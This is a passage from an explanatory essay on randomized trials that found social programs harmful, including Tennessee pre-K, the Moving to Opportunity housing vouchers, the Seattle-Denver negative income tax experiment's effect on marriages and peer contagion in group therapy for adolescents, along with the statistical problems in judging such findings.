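In the group with parental consent, most of the effects on the original tests had also turned slightly negative by third grade, although few were significant. By sixth grade that group was behind on the state tests too. The change of sign is therefore not just a result of comparing different children on different tests.

The lead probably disappeared because preschools concentrate on skills that children can fully master, such as naming the 26 letters, and other children soon learn these in kindergarten. But this catching up could only close the gap. Something else must have made the preschool group fall behind, such as a dislike of school or worse behaviour in class, and the trial does not show what it was.

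Most evaluations of state preschools could not have detected the reversal. They usually compare children who have just finished preschool with slightly younger ones who are just starting. A year later the younger children have been to preschool too, so no untreated group remains. These studies have almost always found benefits, and Tennessee's program did as well as most others when researchers evaluated it this way.

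### Is the Tennessee finding sound?

*A Randomized Control Trial of the Effects of a Statewide Voluntary Prekindergarten* (Lipsey, Farran and Hofer, 2015), a research report, presented the first results through third grade. The results caused an uproar among supporters of preschool. According to Education Week (2018), the researchers then struggled to find a journal that would publish the findings.

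García and Heckman (2024), in *Unsettled Science on Longer-run Effects of Early Education*, call the trial's flaws major. The trial's researchers asked parents for consent after the lottery, and in the first year 46 percent of parents in the preschool group agreed, compared with 32 percent in the control group. Parents who agree may differ from those who don't, which could distort the comparison. This objection applies to the 1,076 children who took individual tests, but the sixth-grade results come from state records, which did not require consent and covered about 90 percent of all 2,990 children. The criticism therefore weakens the evidence for the early benefit more than the evidence for the later harm.

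García and Heckman also point out that 27 percent of the control children went to other preschools, including Head Start, the federal program for poor families. This makes it unclear what Tennessee's program was being compared with. If Head Start were better, the state program could look harmful without being worse than staying at home. But among the control children who stayed out of the state program and whose parents gave interviews, 63 percent were at home with a parent, relative or other carer, so the other preschools would have had to be remarkably good to account for the whole gap.

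The study has weaknesses that García and Heckman do not mention. Durkin and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and for the full sample they could compare the groups at the start only on age, sex, race and language. They also left out 141 children who never appeared in the state's later school records. When they filled in missing results with statistical estimates, the test-score gaps hardly changed, but the differences in special education and major offences shrank and were no longer significant. Another team reanalysed the results through third grade by a different method and got similar answers. Durkin and colleagues later corrected an error in two supplementary tables that did not affect the main estimates.

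The special education figure may not indicate harm, because the preschool children spent an extra year in a school system that screens for learning problems, and pupils tend to keep a special education placement for years. The lower test scores are much stronger evidence of harm. Children who won a place probably learned less by sixth grade than they otherwise would have, though the reason is unknown.

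### Other preschools, and the years after sixth grade

Woodyard, Sass and Fazlul (2025) found a similar pattern in *Assessing the benefits of education in early childhood*, which studied a lottery for places in Georgia's pre-K program. Children who won places started kindergarten ahead in reading and maths, lost the lead within a year and were behind on some measures by fourth grade. In the later grades, poorer children had better results from the program than other children. The researchers seem to have compared winners who attended with losers who went to no Georgia Pre-K site. Families partly made those choices themselves, so this comparison is less reliable than one of everyone in the lottery.

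Results elsewhere are mixed. Teachers College describes a 2024 review of four rigorous evaluations of public preschools, which reported good, bad and null effects. García and Heckman reply that the review ignored two small, intensive American programs from the 1960s and 1970s, whose pupils were still better off in middle age. Whitaker, Burchinal and colleagues suggest that both teaching and the care of children who don't attend preschool have changed since then. If children at home are now better off than in the 1960s, a preschool has to do more to benefit them.

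The most recent large study looks much more favourable. *New 20-year study proves pre-K impacts a child's academic future* (Arean, 2026) describes a study that followed 400,000 pupils in Miami-Dade County and found that those who had attended public school pre-K got better marks and test scores through high school than those from home-based childcare. But parents had chosen the type of care, so the gap may reflect differences between the families.

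The effect in Tennessee could reverse again. Fortune (2022) contrasts the trial with a study of Boston's preschools, whose pupils gained nothing on school tests but were later more likely to finish high school and go to college. The Tennessee children should have finished high school in about 2023 and 2024, and their graduation records would help show whether they benefited in the same way. Durkin's team had a federal grant to follow them through high school, which ended in June 2025. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* (2021) lists only one publication, the paper on sixth grade.

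## Can a program that helps on average harm some of its participants?

In Tennessee, the effect of preschool seemed to change direction as the children grew older. In Moving to Opportunity, a housing experiment, the same offer seems to have helped some children and harmed others. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enrolled 4,604 poor families with children from 1994 to 1998 in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. The families lived in public or subsidised housing in neighbourhoods where at least 40 percent of people were poor.

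*The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) describes how families were randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group got a low-poverty voucher, which subsidised the rent on a private home. For the first year they could use it only in areas where fewer than 10 percent of people were poor, and a local nonprofit helped them search. A second group got an ordinary voucher, which they could use anywhere. The control group got no voucher but could stay in public housing. All three groups paid 30 percent of their income towards rent, so a voucher mainly changed where a family could live rather than what it paid.

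### The offer and the move

Of the families offered a low-poverty voucher, 48 percent used it to move, compared with 63 percent of those offered an ordinary one. The effect of the offer, which HUD calls "intention to treat", therefore differs from the effect of moving, or "treatment on the treated". As with the Tennessee lottery, researchers estimate the effect of moving by dividing the effect of the offer by the share of families who moved.

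The offer of a low-poverty voucher raised the later earnings of younger children by $1,624 a year. About 48 percent of their families moved, so dividing $1,624 by 0.48 puts the effect of moving at roughly $3,400 a year. Chetty and colleagues get $3,477 from a fuller calculation. This method assumes that the offer didn't affect families who stayed, which would be wrong if, say, months of fruitless searching had demoralised some of them.

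The vouchers had no detectable effect on adults' earnings. Adults offered a low-poverty voucher earned $354 a year less than the controls, who averaged $14,381, with a confidence interval from about −$1,570 to +$870. That range makes a large gain from the offer unlikely. But earlier studies of the experiment found that these adults had better mental health and lower rates of extreme obesity and diabetes, and the families felt safer.

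### Opposite results for girls and boys

Four to seven years after the families joined, the economists Jeffrey Kling, Jeffrey Liebman and Lawrence Katz, among others, found that teenage girls in the voucher groups had less distress and depression than girls in the control group, but teenage boys in the voucher groups had more behaviour problems than boys in the control group.

*Associations of Housing Mobility Interventions for Children in High-Poverty Neighborhoods* (Kessler, Duncan and colleagues, 2014) then looked at psychiatric diagnoses 10 to 15 years after the families joined. Interviewers questioned 2,872 adolescents aged 13 to 19, who had all been eight or younger at the start. The table gives the share with each disorder in the past year. Conduct disorder is a persistent pattern of seriously breaking rules or violating other people's rights.

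| | Control | Low-poverty voucher | Ordinary voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys: major depression | 3.5% | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Boys: PTSD | 1.9% | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| Boys: conduct disorder | 2.1% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Girls: major depression | 10.9% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Girls: PTSD | 6.7% | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Girls: conduct disorder | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

All three increases among boys offered a low-poverty voucher were statistically significant, as was the rise in PTSD among boys offered an ordinary voucher. For girls offered an ordinary voucher, the paper reported significant falls in depression and conduct disorder. Two years later the researchers found errors in their tables and replaced the paper. *Notice of Retraction and Replacement* (Kessler, Duncan and Gennetian, 2016) reports the same rates, but the fall in girls' depression narrowly misses significance. Because the rates did not change, the evidence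 for that benefit is only slightly weaker than it first seemed.

With boys and girls combined, the effect on depression almost vanishes. Suppose that 500 boys and 500 girls get the low-poverty offer and that the rates in the table are exactly right:

| | Depressed without the offer | Depressed with the offer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 boys | 17.5 | 35.5 | +18 |
| 500 girls | 54.5 | 32.5 | −22 |
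| All 1,000 | 72 | 68 | −4 |

The voucher offer changed the depression outcome for at least 40 young people. Kessler and colleagues report combined depression rates of 7.1 percent without the offer and 6.8 percent with it, so anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the vouchers made no difference.

The average can mislead even when the two effects don't cancel out. If the benefit to girls had been twice as large, depression among all 1,000 would have fallen from 72 cases to 46, and the program would have looked like a clear success, even though there would still have been 18 more depressed boys.

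### Moving at eight and moving at fifteen

Chetty and colleagues split the children by age instead of sex and used tax records to follow them into adulthood. Children who were under 13 when their families joined averaged eight years old at the time, and the older ones averaged 15. The effects below are for being offered a low-poverty voucher, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

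| | Under 13 at the start | 13 to 18 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings at 24 or older, controls | $11,270 | $15,882 |
| Effect of the offer on earnings | +$1,624 (+$330 to +$2,920) | −$967 (−$2,640 to +$710) |
| In college at ages 18 to 20, controls | 16.5% | 15.6% |
| Effect of the offer on college attendance | +2.5 points (0.3 to 4.7) | −4.3 points (−7.6 to −0.9) |

The younger children were more likely to go to college and earned more. The older ones were less likely to go to college and may have earned less, though chance could explain the difference in earnings. When Chetty and colleagues combined the two age groups, the effect on earnings was +$303, with an interval from about −$830 to +$1,440. Earlier evaluations had also pooled children of all ages, and had measured earnings between the ages of 16 and 21, when even the children who had moved young were not yet earning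 more.

Chetty and colleagues suggest that moving to a very different neighbourhood disrupts a child's life, for example through the loss of friends, but also brings a benefit that grows with each year of childhood spent there. A child who moves at eight has ten years for the benefit to make up for the disruption, while one who moves at 15 has three. When they fitted a straight line to the results, the gain in earnings shrank by $364 for each year older a child was at the move and reached zero at about 13. But the same pattern would appear if the years in a better neighbourhood mattered little and moving was harder on teenagers. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a child who moves later always has less childhood left.

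### When to believe a subgroup finding

Others had already divided the Moving to Opportunity families by sex, race and city before Chetty and colleagues looked at age, so a false positive somewhere was likely. A subgroup finding is more credible if someone predicted it, and Chetty and colleagues say they went back to the experiment with a specific hypothesis. In a study of more than five million families who had moved between areas, Chetty and Hendren had found that children gained more from a better area the younger they were when they moved. Chetty and colleagues also ran a joint test that allowed for all the main subgroups researchers had examined, and found that chance alone was unlikely to explain the younger children's gains.

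Moving the dividing line to 12 or 14 made little difference to the results. The size of the gain is less certain. Adjusting for family background reduces it from $1,624 to $1,299. Also restricting the analysis to employer-reported wages reduces it further, to about $1,020, which is not statistically significant.

The difference between boys and girls was unexpected when it was first found. Kessler and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and the experiment was not designed to change mental disorders. But the earlier follow-up had given them a reason to expect a difference. Most of the teenagers in that follow-up had been 9 to 16 when their families joined, so the later interviews were mostly with different children. This makes the result a partial replication, though one from a separate experiment in other cities would be more convincing.

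Researchers also need to test the difference between the groups directly, because an effect can be significant among girls and not among boys just by chance. If a sample splits into equal halves, the standard error of the difference between them is twice that of the overall effect, so a trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between boys and girls as to detect an average effect of the same size. Kessler and colleagues ran this test and, after correcting for the number of disorders, found that the effect differed by sex for depression, PTSD and conduct disorder, but not for the other three disorders they examined. Chetty and colleagues likewise found a significant difference between the effects on younger and older children's earnings.

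A sound subgroup is also defined by traits people had before the program began. A child's sex and starting age meet this condition, so chance still decided which teenage boys, for example, got an offer. The Cambridge-Somerville boys who went to camp more than once are not a sound subgroup, because counsellors picked them after the coin toss. Even with sound subgroups, a trial can show that an effect differed by age without showing that age was the reason, because families with teenagers may differ from families with small children in other ways.

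The suburban result for D.A.R.E. falls well short of these standards. The idea that debriefing harms the most distressed patients is more plausible, but the evidence for it comes from very few people.

### Were the boys really harmed?

The PTSD figures were statistical estimates. *Early-childhood housing mobility and subsequent PTSD in adolescence* (Norris and Wilson, 2016) reports that the interview was too short to diagnose PTSD, so Kessler's team used a formula based on a national survey of adults to estimate each adolescent's chance of having it. A computer then randomly assigned each adolescent a yes or no according to that chance. In the formula, a severe beating by a parent in childhood lowered the estimated chance of PTSD almost as much as a sexual assault raised it. The team also statistically filled in the results of 456 boys, about a quarter of the total, whom nobody had interviewed,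 and included them in the analysis.

Norris and Wilson reran the analysis hundreds of times with different random draws and different versions of the formula. The size of the effect depended on choices that should not matter, such as the number used to start the random-number generator, but most of the reruns still showed significantly more PTSD among boys offered a low-poverty voucher. However, rerunning the formula can't correct the result if the formula doesn't work for teenagers from poor neighbourhoods.

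It is also somewhat unclear what a higher PTSD score would mean. *Moving to opportunity?* (Norris, 2016) cites a study in Birmingham, Alabama, in which children exposed to a lot of violence in their neighbourhood seemed less affected by violence at home and at school. Boys who stayed in the housing projects might therefore have reported fewer symptoms because they had become numb to violence, in which case fewer symptoms would not indicate better mental health. Norris planned to test this idea but turned to the problem with the diagnoses instead. Numbness to violence would not readily explain the rise in conduct disorder.

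The newest analysis casts more doubt on the finding about depression. Krasnova, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect effect, through aspects of neighborhood affluence and racial/ethnic composition*, studied about 3,300 Black and Hispanic adolescents from the experiment and combined the two voucher groups. Among boys, vouchers raised PTSD by about 2 percentage points (interval 1 to 3) but had no effect on major depression (−2 to +2). Combining the groups can't fully explain the difference from Kessler and colleagues, who found higher rates of depression in both groups, which together imply a rise of about 3 points. The new analysis also left out Baltimore, covered a wider age range, and gave extra weight to some interviewed adolescents instead of filling in results for those not interviewed. Any of these choices could explain the difference, which makes the depression finding less secure.

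The evidence for behaviour problems is somewhat stronger, because they appeared among boys in both the earlier and later follow-ups. Krasnova and colleagues did not analyse conduct disorder separately, but for a broader category that includes it, they estimate a rise of 2 points among boys, with an interval from −2 to +6. The vouchers probably made some boys' behaviour worse during adolescence, but the evidence that they caused depression is now weak.

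None of the explanations for the boys' results has strong support. Vouchers led to about 0.6 extra moves per child for boys and girls alike, so moving house can explain the difference between them only if boys cope with it less well. Adding the number of moves to the analysis hardly changed that difference. Krasnova and colleagues also tested whether richer and slightly less segregated surroundings had harmed the boys, perhaps because they felt poor beside their neighbours or met more discrimination. These changes seemed to account for a 2-point rise in mood disorders such as depression. But the total effect on boys' mood disorders was only 1 point and could easily be zero, so there may be no rise to explain. The new surroundings had no apparent effect on PTSD, and if anything they improved boys' behaviour.

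Another possible explanation is the influence of the boys' friends. Earlier analyses found that boys in the voucher groups were more likely to befriend peers who used drugs. This would fit the behaviour problems best, and it resembles the peer contagion that Dishion, McCord and Poulin suspected had occurred at summer camp. The evidence is only suggestive, because the trial randomly assigned vouchers but not friends.

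There is no sign that boys who moved young earned less as adults. Among children under 13 at the start, the offer raised boys' earnings by an estimated $1,679 a year and girls' by $1,439, though neither figure is statistically significant on its own. The earnings data mostly cover different boys from those in Kessler's study, so they don't show that the boys in that study recovered. Those boys were up to eight years old at the start and under four on average, while the earnings data cover only children who were at least six.

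Evidence from another housing program, HOPE VI, fits the difference between children and adults. The program rebuilt run-down public housing as mixed-income neighbourhoods. Spotlight on Poverty reports that *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) found large economic gains for children and negligible ones for adults. The sites were not chosen at random, so the study compared them with similar housing that was not rebuilt. A later experiment, which helped families with vouchers move to better areas, may provide a randomized test of the age pattern. The research organisation MDRC registered a long-term follow-up of that experiment in June, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Creating Moves to Opportunity* (2026).

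## What happens when a finding of harm is itself mistaken?

Later work has weakened several findings of harm, including those of early deaths among the Cambridge-Somerville men and depression among boys in Moving to Opportunity. People may act on such a finding before later work weakens it. In the late 1970s, a report that a guaranteed income broke up marriages helped turn Congress against the idea, and no one published a dissenting analysis for about ten years.

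The policy was a negative income tax, which guarantees a family a minimum income and reduces the payments as the family earns more. Under one plan, a couple with two children got $3,800 a year if they earned nothing, and the payment fell by 50 cents for every dollar they earned. If they earned $4,000, they got $1,800, and at $7,600 the payments stopped. The median American family income at the time was $10,300.

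The US government paid for four experiments with such plans between 1968 and 1981, mainly to find out how much less people would work. Many supporters also hoped the plans would keep families together. The main welfare program, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), paid single mothers but very few couples, so a poor father could raise his family's income by leaving.

The last and largest experiment began in Seattle in 1970 and later expanded to Denver. *Marital Breakups in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) describes its four groups. Among couples with children, 473 got the guarantee, 544 got subsidised job training and counselling, 870 got both, and 547 got neither but could still apply for AFDC if they separated. The experiment assigned families with similar incomes to these groups at random. The guarantee had 11 versions and lasted three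 years for most families and five for some.

### More separations, mostly on the smallest payments

In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that separations had nearly doubled among couples offered the guarantee. In their final 1983 report, they put the increase at 40 to 60 percent for white and black couples. The table gives their results for the first three years, as reported in *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988). Each figure is the separation rate among couples offered the guarantee divided by the rate among the controls.

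| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three-year plans | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| All five-year plans | 1.53 | 1.57 | 1.01 |
| Five-year plans, lowest guarantee ($3,800) | 1.82 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Five-year plans, highest guarantee ($5,600) | 1.14 | 1.20 | 0.66 |

Among the controls, 16 percent of white couples and 24 percent of black couples separated within three years. Multiplying those rates by the five-year ratios would give about 23 and 35 percent.

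The sociologists' main explanation was that the guarantee made wives less dependent on their husbands. A mother who left could count on an income, so she had less reason to stay in an unhappy marriage. But the money also eased the strain on couples, which should have prevented some separations.

The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with this. The lowest guarantee offered a separated mother of two $3,200 a year, about what AFDC would have paid her anyway, and it also paid couples who stayed together. On financial grounds alone, it should have kept more couples together. Instead, couples offered this guarantee had the largest increase in separations, while those offered the most generous plans, which guaranteed a separated mother $5,000, showed the smallest effect.

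Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan (1980), in *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution*, inferred that the guarantee differed from welfare in more than money. It was easier to get, wives in the experiment knew more about it, and it may have carried less stigma. If so, even a small guarantee might have made wives feel more independent, and larger ones might have offset this by relieving more strain. That is possible, but nobody had measured stigma. Cain and Wissoker thought that not knowing about AFDC, or the trouble of applying for it, would delay a separation by weeks or months at most.

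### The finding reaches Congress

President Carter's administration had proposed cash and jobs for poor two-parent families, arguing in part that this would help keep them together. At Senate hearings in November 1978, a Labor Department official called the effects seen in the experiments marginal. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired hearings on the plan, asked whether a 60 percent increase was marginal. He said he could accept men working about three hours less a week, but that "breaking up families is a large event".

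Moynihan, an early supporter of the negative income tax, withdrew his support because of both the effect on marriage and the cost of people working less, according to the economics website Econlib. A later review of the hearings concluded that the marriage finding had persuaded key politicians.

The reported effect also got larger as others repeated the finding. Martin Anderson, a prominent critic of welfare, wrote that family breakup among white couples on the $3,800 guarantee had increased by 244 percent over two years. The sociologists had found that breakup roughly doubled overall, so Anderson may have mistaken a ratio of 2.44 for an increase of 244 percent.

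### Cain and Wissoker's reanalysis

Cain and Wissoker published their reanalysis in a sociology journal in 1990. In an earlier version, *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment* (1988), they first reproduced the original results, then changed the method one step at a time.

| Comparison with the controls | Ratio of separation rates |
|---|---|
| White and black couples on five-year plans | 1.53 and 1.57 |
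| All ethnic groups, three- and five-year plans together | 1.20 |
| Guarantee without training, couples with children, all years of data | 1.13 |
| The same, adjusted for couples who dropped out | 1.04 |

The largest drop came from counting all the couples. The famous figure of 40 to 60 percent described only white and black couples on five-year plans, who made up a quarter of the couples offered a guarantee.

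The next step removed childless couples, about a tenth of the sample, because they could not have claimed AFDC after separating. It also removed couples who had been offered training along with the guarantee, because training might itself break up marriages, for example by helping wives earn more. The remaining increase of 13 percent was not statistically significant.

Removing the couples offered training is reasonable, but it discards most of the evidence about the guarantee. Couples offered both the guarantee and training separated at a rate about 38 percent above the controls', and those offered only training at a rate about 12 percent above. If the two effects multiply, the guarantee accounts for an increase of about 23 percent in the combined group. The smaller sample is also much less informative. With roughly a hundred separations in each group, the 95% interval around the estimated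 13 percent increase runs from about a 14 percent decrease to a 49 percent increase, so it still includes an increase of 40 percent.

The next problem was that more control couples dropped out of the study, about 20 percent against 12 percent of the treated couples. A wife on the guarantee had a good reason to stay in touch after a separation, because her payments usually went up. A separated wife in the control group had no such reason, so the researchers had probably missed more separations among the controls. Cain and Wissoker assumed that control couples who left had separated 25 percent more often than those who stayed, and that couples on the guarantee who left had separated half as often. This adjustment brought the ratio down to 1.04. Its direction is plausible, but nobody could check the assumptions that determine its size.

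Finally, Cain and Wissoker allowed the separation rate to change over time. A wife who meant to leave had a reason to do so before the payments ended, so the guarantee might have brought separations forward without causing more of them. Before any adjustment for dropouts, the estimated share of couples who had separated was 17 percent higher than among the controls after three years, 5 percent higher after five, and 3 percent lower after seven. This pattern is consistent with separations that merely came early. But few families stayed in the experiment for more than three years, and the evidence for a difference in trends was weak (it would arise by chance about 13 percent of the time).

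The reanalysis did not solve the puzzle of the generous plans. Cain and Wissoker still found that the more wives stood to receive if they separated, the less likely they were to separate.

### The reply, and a problem in Seattle

In a reply published the same year, Hannan and Tuma maintained that the guarantee had increased separations. The original team had already defended several of the disputed choices in its final report. It had emphasised the five-year plans because they were more like a permanent program, and it had tested models in which the effect changed over time and found no significant variation. In 1987 another researcher, Keeley, had also found a sizeable increase, using the same data and a different method.

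*What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) provides the most important new evidence by analysing the two cities separately. With the cities combined, the guarantee raised the share of couples who ever separated by 4 percentage points, or about 16 percent. The increase was 7 points in Seattle but only 1.5 in Denver, where it was not significant. A similar experiment in Manitoba, Canada, showed almost no effect.

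Random assignment also seems to have gone wrong in Seattle. Before the payments began, men in the treated group earned less than the controls and were more likely to be on welfare. All the controls joined in December 1970, while half of the treated families joined between August and October 1971, after layoffs at Boeing had pushed local unemployment to 14 percent. Riddell and Riddell suspect that this timing produced the imbalance. Families already in financial trouble may well have been more likely to separate whether or not they received payments.

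Riddell and Riddell go slightly too far in rejecting the divorce finding altogether. Denver had about 1,500 couples, so the interval around its estimate runs from roughly −3 to +6 percentage points, and an increase of a few points remains possible. But there is now little reason to believe the guarantee raised separations by 40 to 60 percent.

The guarantee may have done harm in other ways. In *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, Price and Song traced the Seattle and Denver families through Social Security records and found that treated adults earned $1,800 less a year after the experiment. The faulty assignment in Seattle could have distorted that result too.

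### What recent trials find about couples

Baby's First Years, an American trial that began in 2018, randomly assigned 1,000 low-income mothers to receive either $333 or $20 a month after giving birth. *Income Support, Marriage, and Family Stability*, by Shah, Gennetian and colleagues, found that a year later, mothers who received the larger payment were 5.2 percentage points more likely to be married to the child's father. The gap later narrowed as more mothers in the $20 group married. After three years there was no sign that the larger payment had increased single parenthood.

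Another analysis of the trial covered 443 women who were in a relationship with the child's father when the payments began. According to Chambana Today's *Monthly cash payments show limited impact on couple relationships*, the money made little difference to the quality or stability of those relationships, except in one of the four states.

A larger payment of $1,000 a month for three years also had no effect on household stability, compared with $50 a month. The effect on couples' feelings is less clear. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* reports suggestive evidence that people who got the larger payment trusted their partners more. Another version of the paper, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers*, reports that they trusted their partners less and were less likely to be happy in the relationship. Because the effect on trust changes sign between versions, it is safer not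 to rely on either finding.

These trials count against the idea that extra money generally breaks couples up, but they don't directly test the 1970s plans. Baby's First Years paid mothers the same amount whether they married or separated, while a wife's payments under the negative income tax usually rose when her husband left.

### Twenty outcomes and one false alarm

The director of the Seattle-Denver experiment wrote that its designers had considered only how much people worked. The team turned its full attention to marriage after the first results were unexpectedly bad. Ignoring those results would have been irresponsible, but the more outcomes researchers examine, the more likely they are to find a harm that isn't there.

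McCord tested many outcomes, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number tested. If researchers test 20 independent outcomes of a program that does nothing, each at the 5% level, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). On average, half of false alarms will look like harm, so the chance of at least one false finding of harm is about 40 percent (1 − 0.975²⁰).

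Researchers can guard against this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 outcomes, each result must then be significant at the 0.25% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm just below 5%. But this makes real harms easier to miss. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a particular harm at the 5% level has only about a 41% chance at the 0.25% level. A better solution is to treat an unexpected harm as a hypothesis and test it on new people, as the Manitoba data eventually made possible.

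Chance is probably not the main reason for the divorce finding, since the increase in the combined data is significant at the 1% level. Correcting for multiple tests would not fix a faulty assignment in Seattle.

### Ending a good program or keeping a bad one

After a disputed finding of harm, the person deciding on a program may mistakenly keep a harmful one, which hurts the people in it, or end a good one, which deprives people of its benefits. If p is the probability that the program is harmful, H the harm it would then do each year, and B the good it would otherwise do each year, ending it is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)B. If H and B are equal, this is true when harm is more likely than not. If H is three times B, it is true when the chance of harm is above 25 percent. A significance test does not account for the relative sizes of H and B.

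By this reasoning, the same evidence of harm should count more against some programs than others. Prison visits for teenagers have little purpose except to prevent crime, so if they don't do that, ending them loses almost nothing. A guaranteed income gives poor families money, which is a benefit whatever happens to their marriages. It is also unclear how far separations should count as harm, since some wives may have used the money to leave violent or miserable marriages. Cain and Wissoker wrote that they could not say whether the program's effect on marriages had made life better or worse for parents and children.

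Wrongly ending a program may also be harder to correct than wrongly continuing one. Researchers can test a program that is still running, but one that has ended, or never started, produces no new evidence. Riddell and Riddell note that the experiments of the 1970s are still the main evidence on how a basic income would work in rich countries.

Running a second trial can be much better than deciding quickly. Suppose a program is equally likely to do good or harm, by the same amount each year, and would otherwise run for 20 years. Ending it permanently has an expected loss of ten years' benefit, and keeping it permanently has an expected loss of ten years' harm. If a two-year trial could settle the question, the expected loss would fall to one year's worth, whether the program continued or stopped in the meantime. If the harm would be three times as large as the benefit, continuing during the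 trial would have three times the expected loss of stopping, so the program should stop for everyone outside the trial.

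## Why would help make people worse?

A second trial can settle whether a program does harm without showing why, and people designing the next program need to know why to decide what to change. Researchers have proposed several explanations that could apply to more than one of the programs described so far. They have tested peer contagion far more than the others.

### Peer contagion

Services often help troubled teenagers in groups so that one adult can see eight or ten at once. In *When interventions harm* (1999), Dishion, McCord and Poulin argued that this can backfire. A boy who tells the group about a theft or a fight gets laughs and attention, which make him more likely to steal or fight again.

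The idea drew on a study in which Dishion's team videotaped 206 pairs of friends, all teenage boys, talking for 25 minutes, as Mager, Milich and colleagues (2005) describe in *Intervention Groups for Adolescents With Conduct Problems*. Pairs with no history of delinquency mostly laughed or smiled at ordinary talk, while delinquent pairs did so more at talk of breaking rules. Two years later, boys from pairs that had rewarded such talk were more likely to have started using drugs or other substances, and were more violent, by their own accounts and by police accounts. But the boys had chosen their friends, and a boy already heading for trouble may pick a friend who enjoys his stories. The recordings therefore can't show that the laughter caused the violence.

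Dishion's team also ran a trial in Oregon, the Adolescent Transitions Program, with 119 high-risk boys and girls whose average age was 12, according to the American Psychological Association's *Group interventions for troubled adolescents* (1999). The trial had four arms of about 30 families. For 12 weeks, families got a group for parents, a group for teenagers, both, or only videotapes and written material. The researchers later added an untreated comparison group, which they had not chosen at random.

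Families got on somewhat better at first, but then the teenagers who had been in groups began to look worse than the controls. The table gives their results as reported in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* (Weiss, Caron and colleagues, 2005).

| | End of program | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, by their own account | Worse | Worse | Borderline | Worse |
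| Smoking, by breath test | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not reported | Not reported |
| Delinquency, rated by teachers | No significant difference | Worse | Borderline | Borderline |
| Behaviour problems, rated by parents | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not reported | Not reported |

*3-Year Iatrogenic Effects* (Poulin, Dishion and Burraston, 2001) found that the groups particularly affected teenagers who had been the least delinquent at the start. We would expect this if delinquency spread by contagion, since these teenagers had the most to learn from the others, but it is a subgroup finding from a small trial.

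Weiss and colleagues doubt that the groups did harm. Dishion's team formed the hypothesis after seeing the data, and several of the results are borderline. The groups for parents also did little good, although such training usually works. This suggests a problem with the controls, since the tapes and booklets may have helped the families who got them. Weiss and colleagues also stress the breath tests, but these are weaker evidence than they look, because carbon monoxide leaves the body within about a day and the test would miss a 13-year-old who smokes only at weekends. The trial gives good reason to suspect that the groups did harm, but not much more than that.

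Some experts already treated the suspicion as a rule. Mager and colleagues quote Alan Kazdin, a leading figure in the treatment of conduct disorders, as saying in 2000 that "group therapy for behavior disordered children is an absolute no-no".

### Are groups harmful on average?

Weiss and colleagues tested that rule with a meta-analysis of 66 studies of treatment for children's conduct problems. Treatments that included a peer group had an average effect size of 0.79 in the children's favour, compared with 0.68 for those that did not, and were less likely to have a negative result (8 percent against 12 percent). Even in groups made up entirely of aggressive or delinquent children aged 10 to 14, where contagion should be worst, the average was 0.52 in favour of treatment. Only one of their 18 tests suggested contagion, with a borderline finding that group treatments were most likely to have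 a negative result at about age 11.

They also point out that a group takes up little time. Teenagers spend about a third of their waking hours, or some 37 hours a week, with other young people. Twelve sessions of an hour and a half would total 18 hours, so the whole course would add only about half of what they spend with other young people in a single week. The teenagers in the group probably have delinquent friends already, too. However, a group might have a larger effect if its members became friends and kept meeting afterwards.

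These averages are reassuring mainly about structured therapy, because most of the group treatments (87 percent) used behavioural methods such as social skills training, which leave less room for idle talk than a summer camp or youth club. There were also signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. That would have distorted the comparison with individual treatments only if it was more common for group treatments, which nobody can rule out.

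### Does adult structure help?

Gottfredson looked for contagion directly in an after-school program at five middle schools in Maryland. Her team randomly assigned 224 pupils to the program and 223 to a control group, and observers watched about 3,000 five-minute periods of activity. When a pupil was violent, other pupils encouraged it 78 percent of the time, while adults reacted neutrally 80 percent of the time. Pupils encouraged milder misbehaviour in 55 to 57 percent of cases during lessons and tutoring, and in 69 to 76 percent during less structured activities such as games and snacks.

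The more structured activities therefore had less encouragement and less violence, although a fight can itself disrupt a well-organised activity. But after a year, the pupils in the program behaved no worse than the controls. Contagion may have cancelled out some benefit, as Gottfredson suggests, or the laughter may not have mattered much.

An earlier school program in Charleston, South Carolina, had more worrying results. It offered high-risk pupils tutoring and counselling in small groups outside their regular classes, and 1,161 referred pupils were randomly assigned to take part or serve as controls. Of the 12th graders, 76 percent of participants graduated, compared with 42 percent of controls. Yet participants reported more drug use overall, and in one of the seven schools the gap was about half a standard deviation. Staff interviewed at that school couldn't recite the principles meant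 to guide their work. Contagion could explain the higher drug use, but nobody measured what happened in the groups.

A trial in an American juvenile court is evidence against contagion. It randomly assigned young offenders to a volunteer mentor, a volunteer tutor, group counselling led by a volunteer, or ordinary probation services. Offenders who got any of the three kinds of volunteer help did worse on one of four measures than those who got ordinary probation, even though only the counselling brought offenders together. The volunteers had very little training, which may have been the problem.

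### Would mixed groups be safer?

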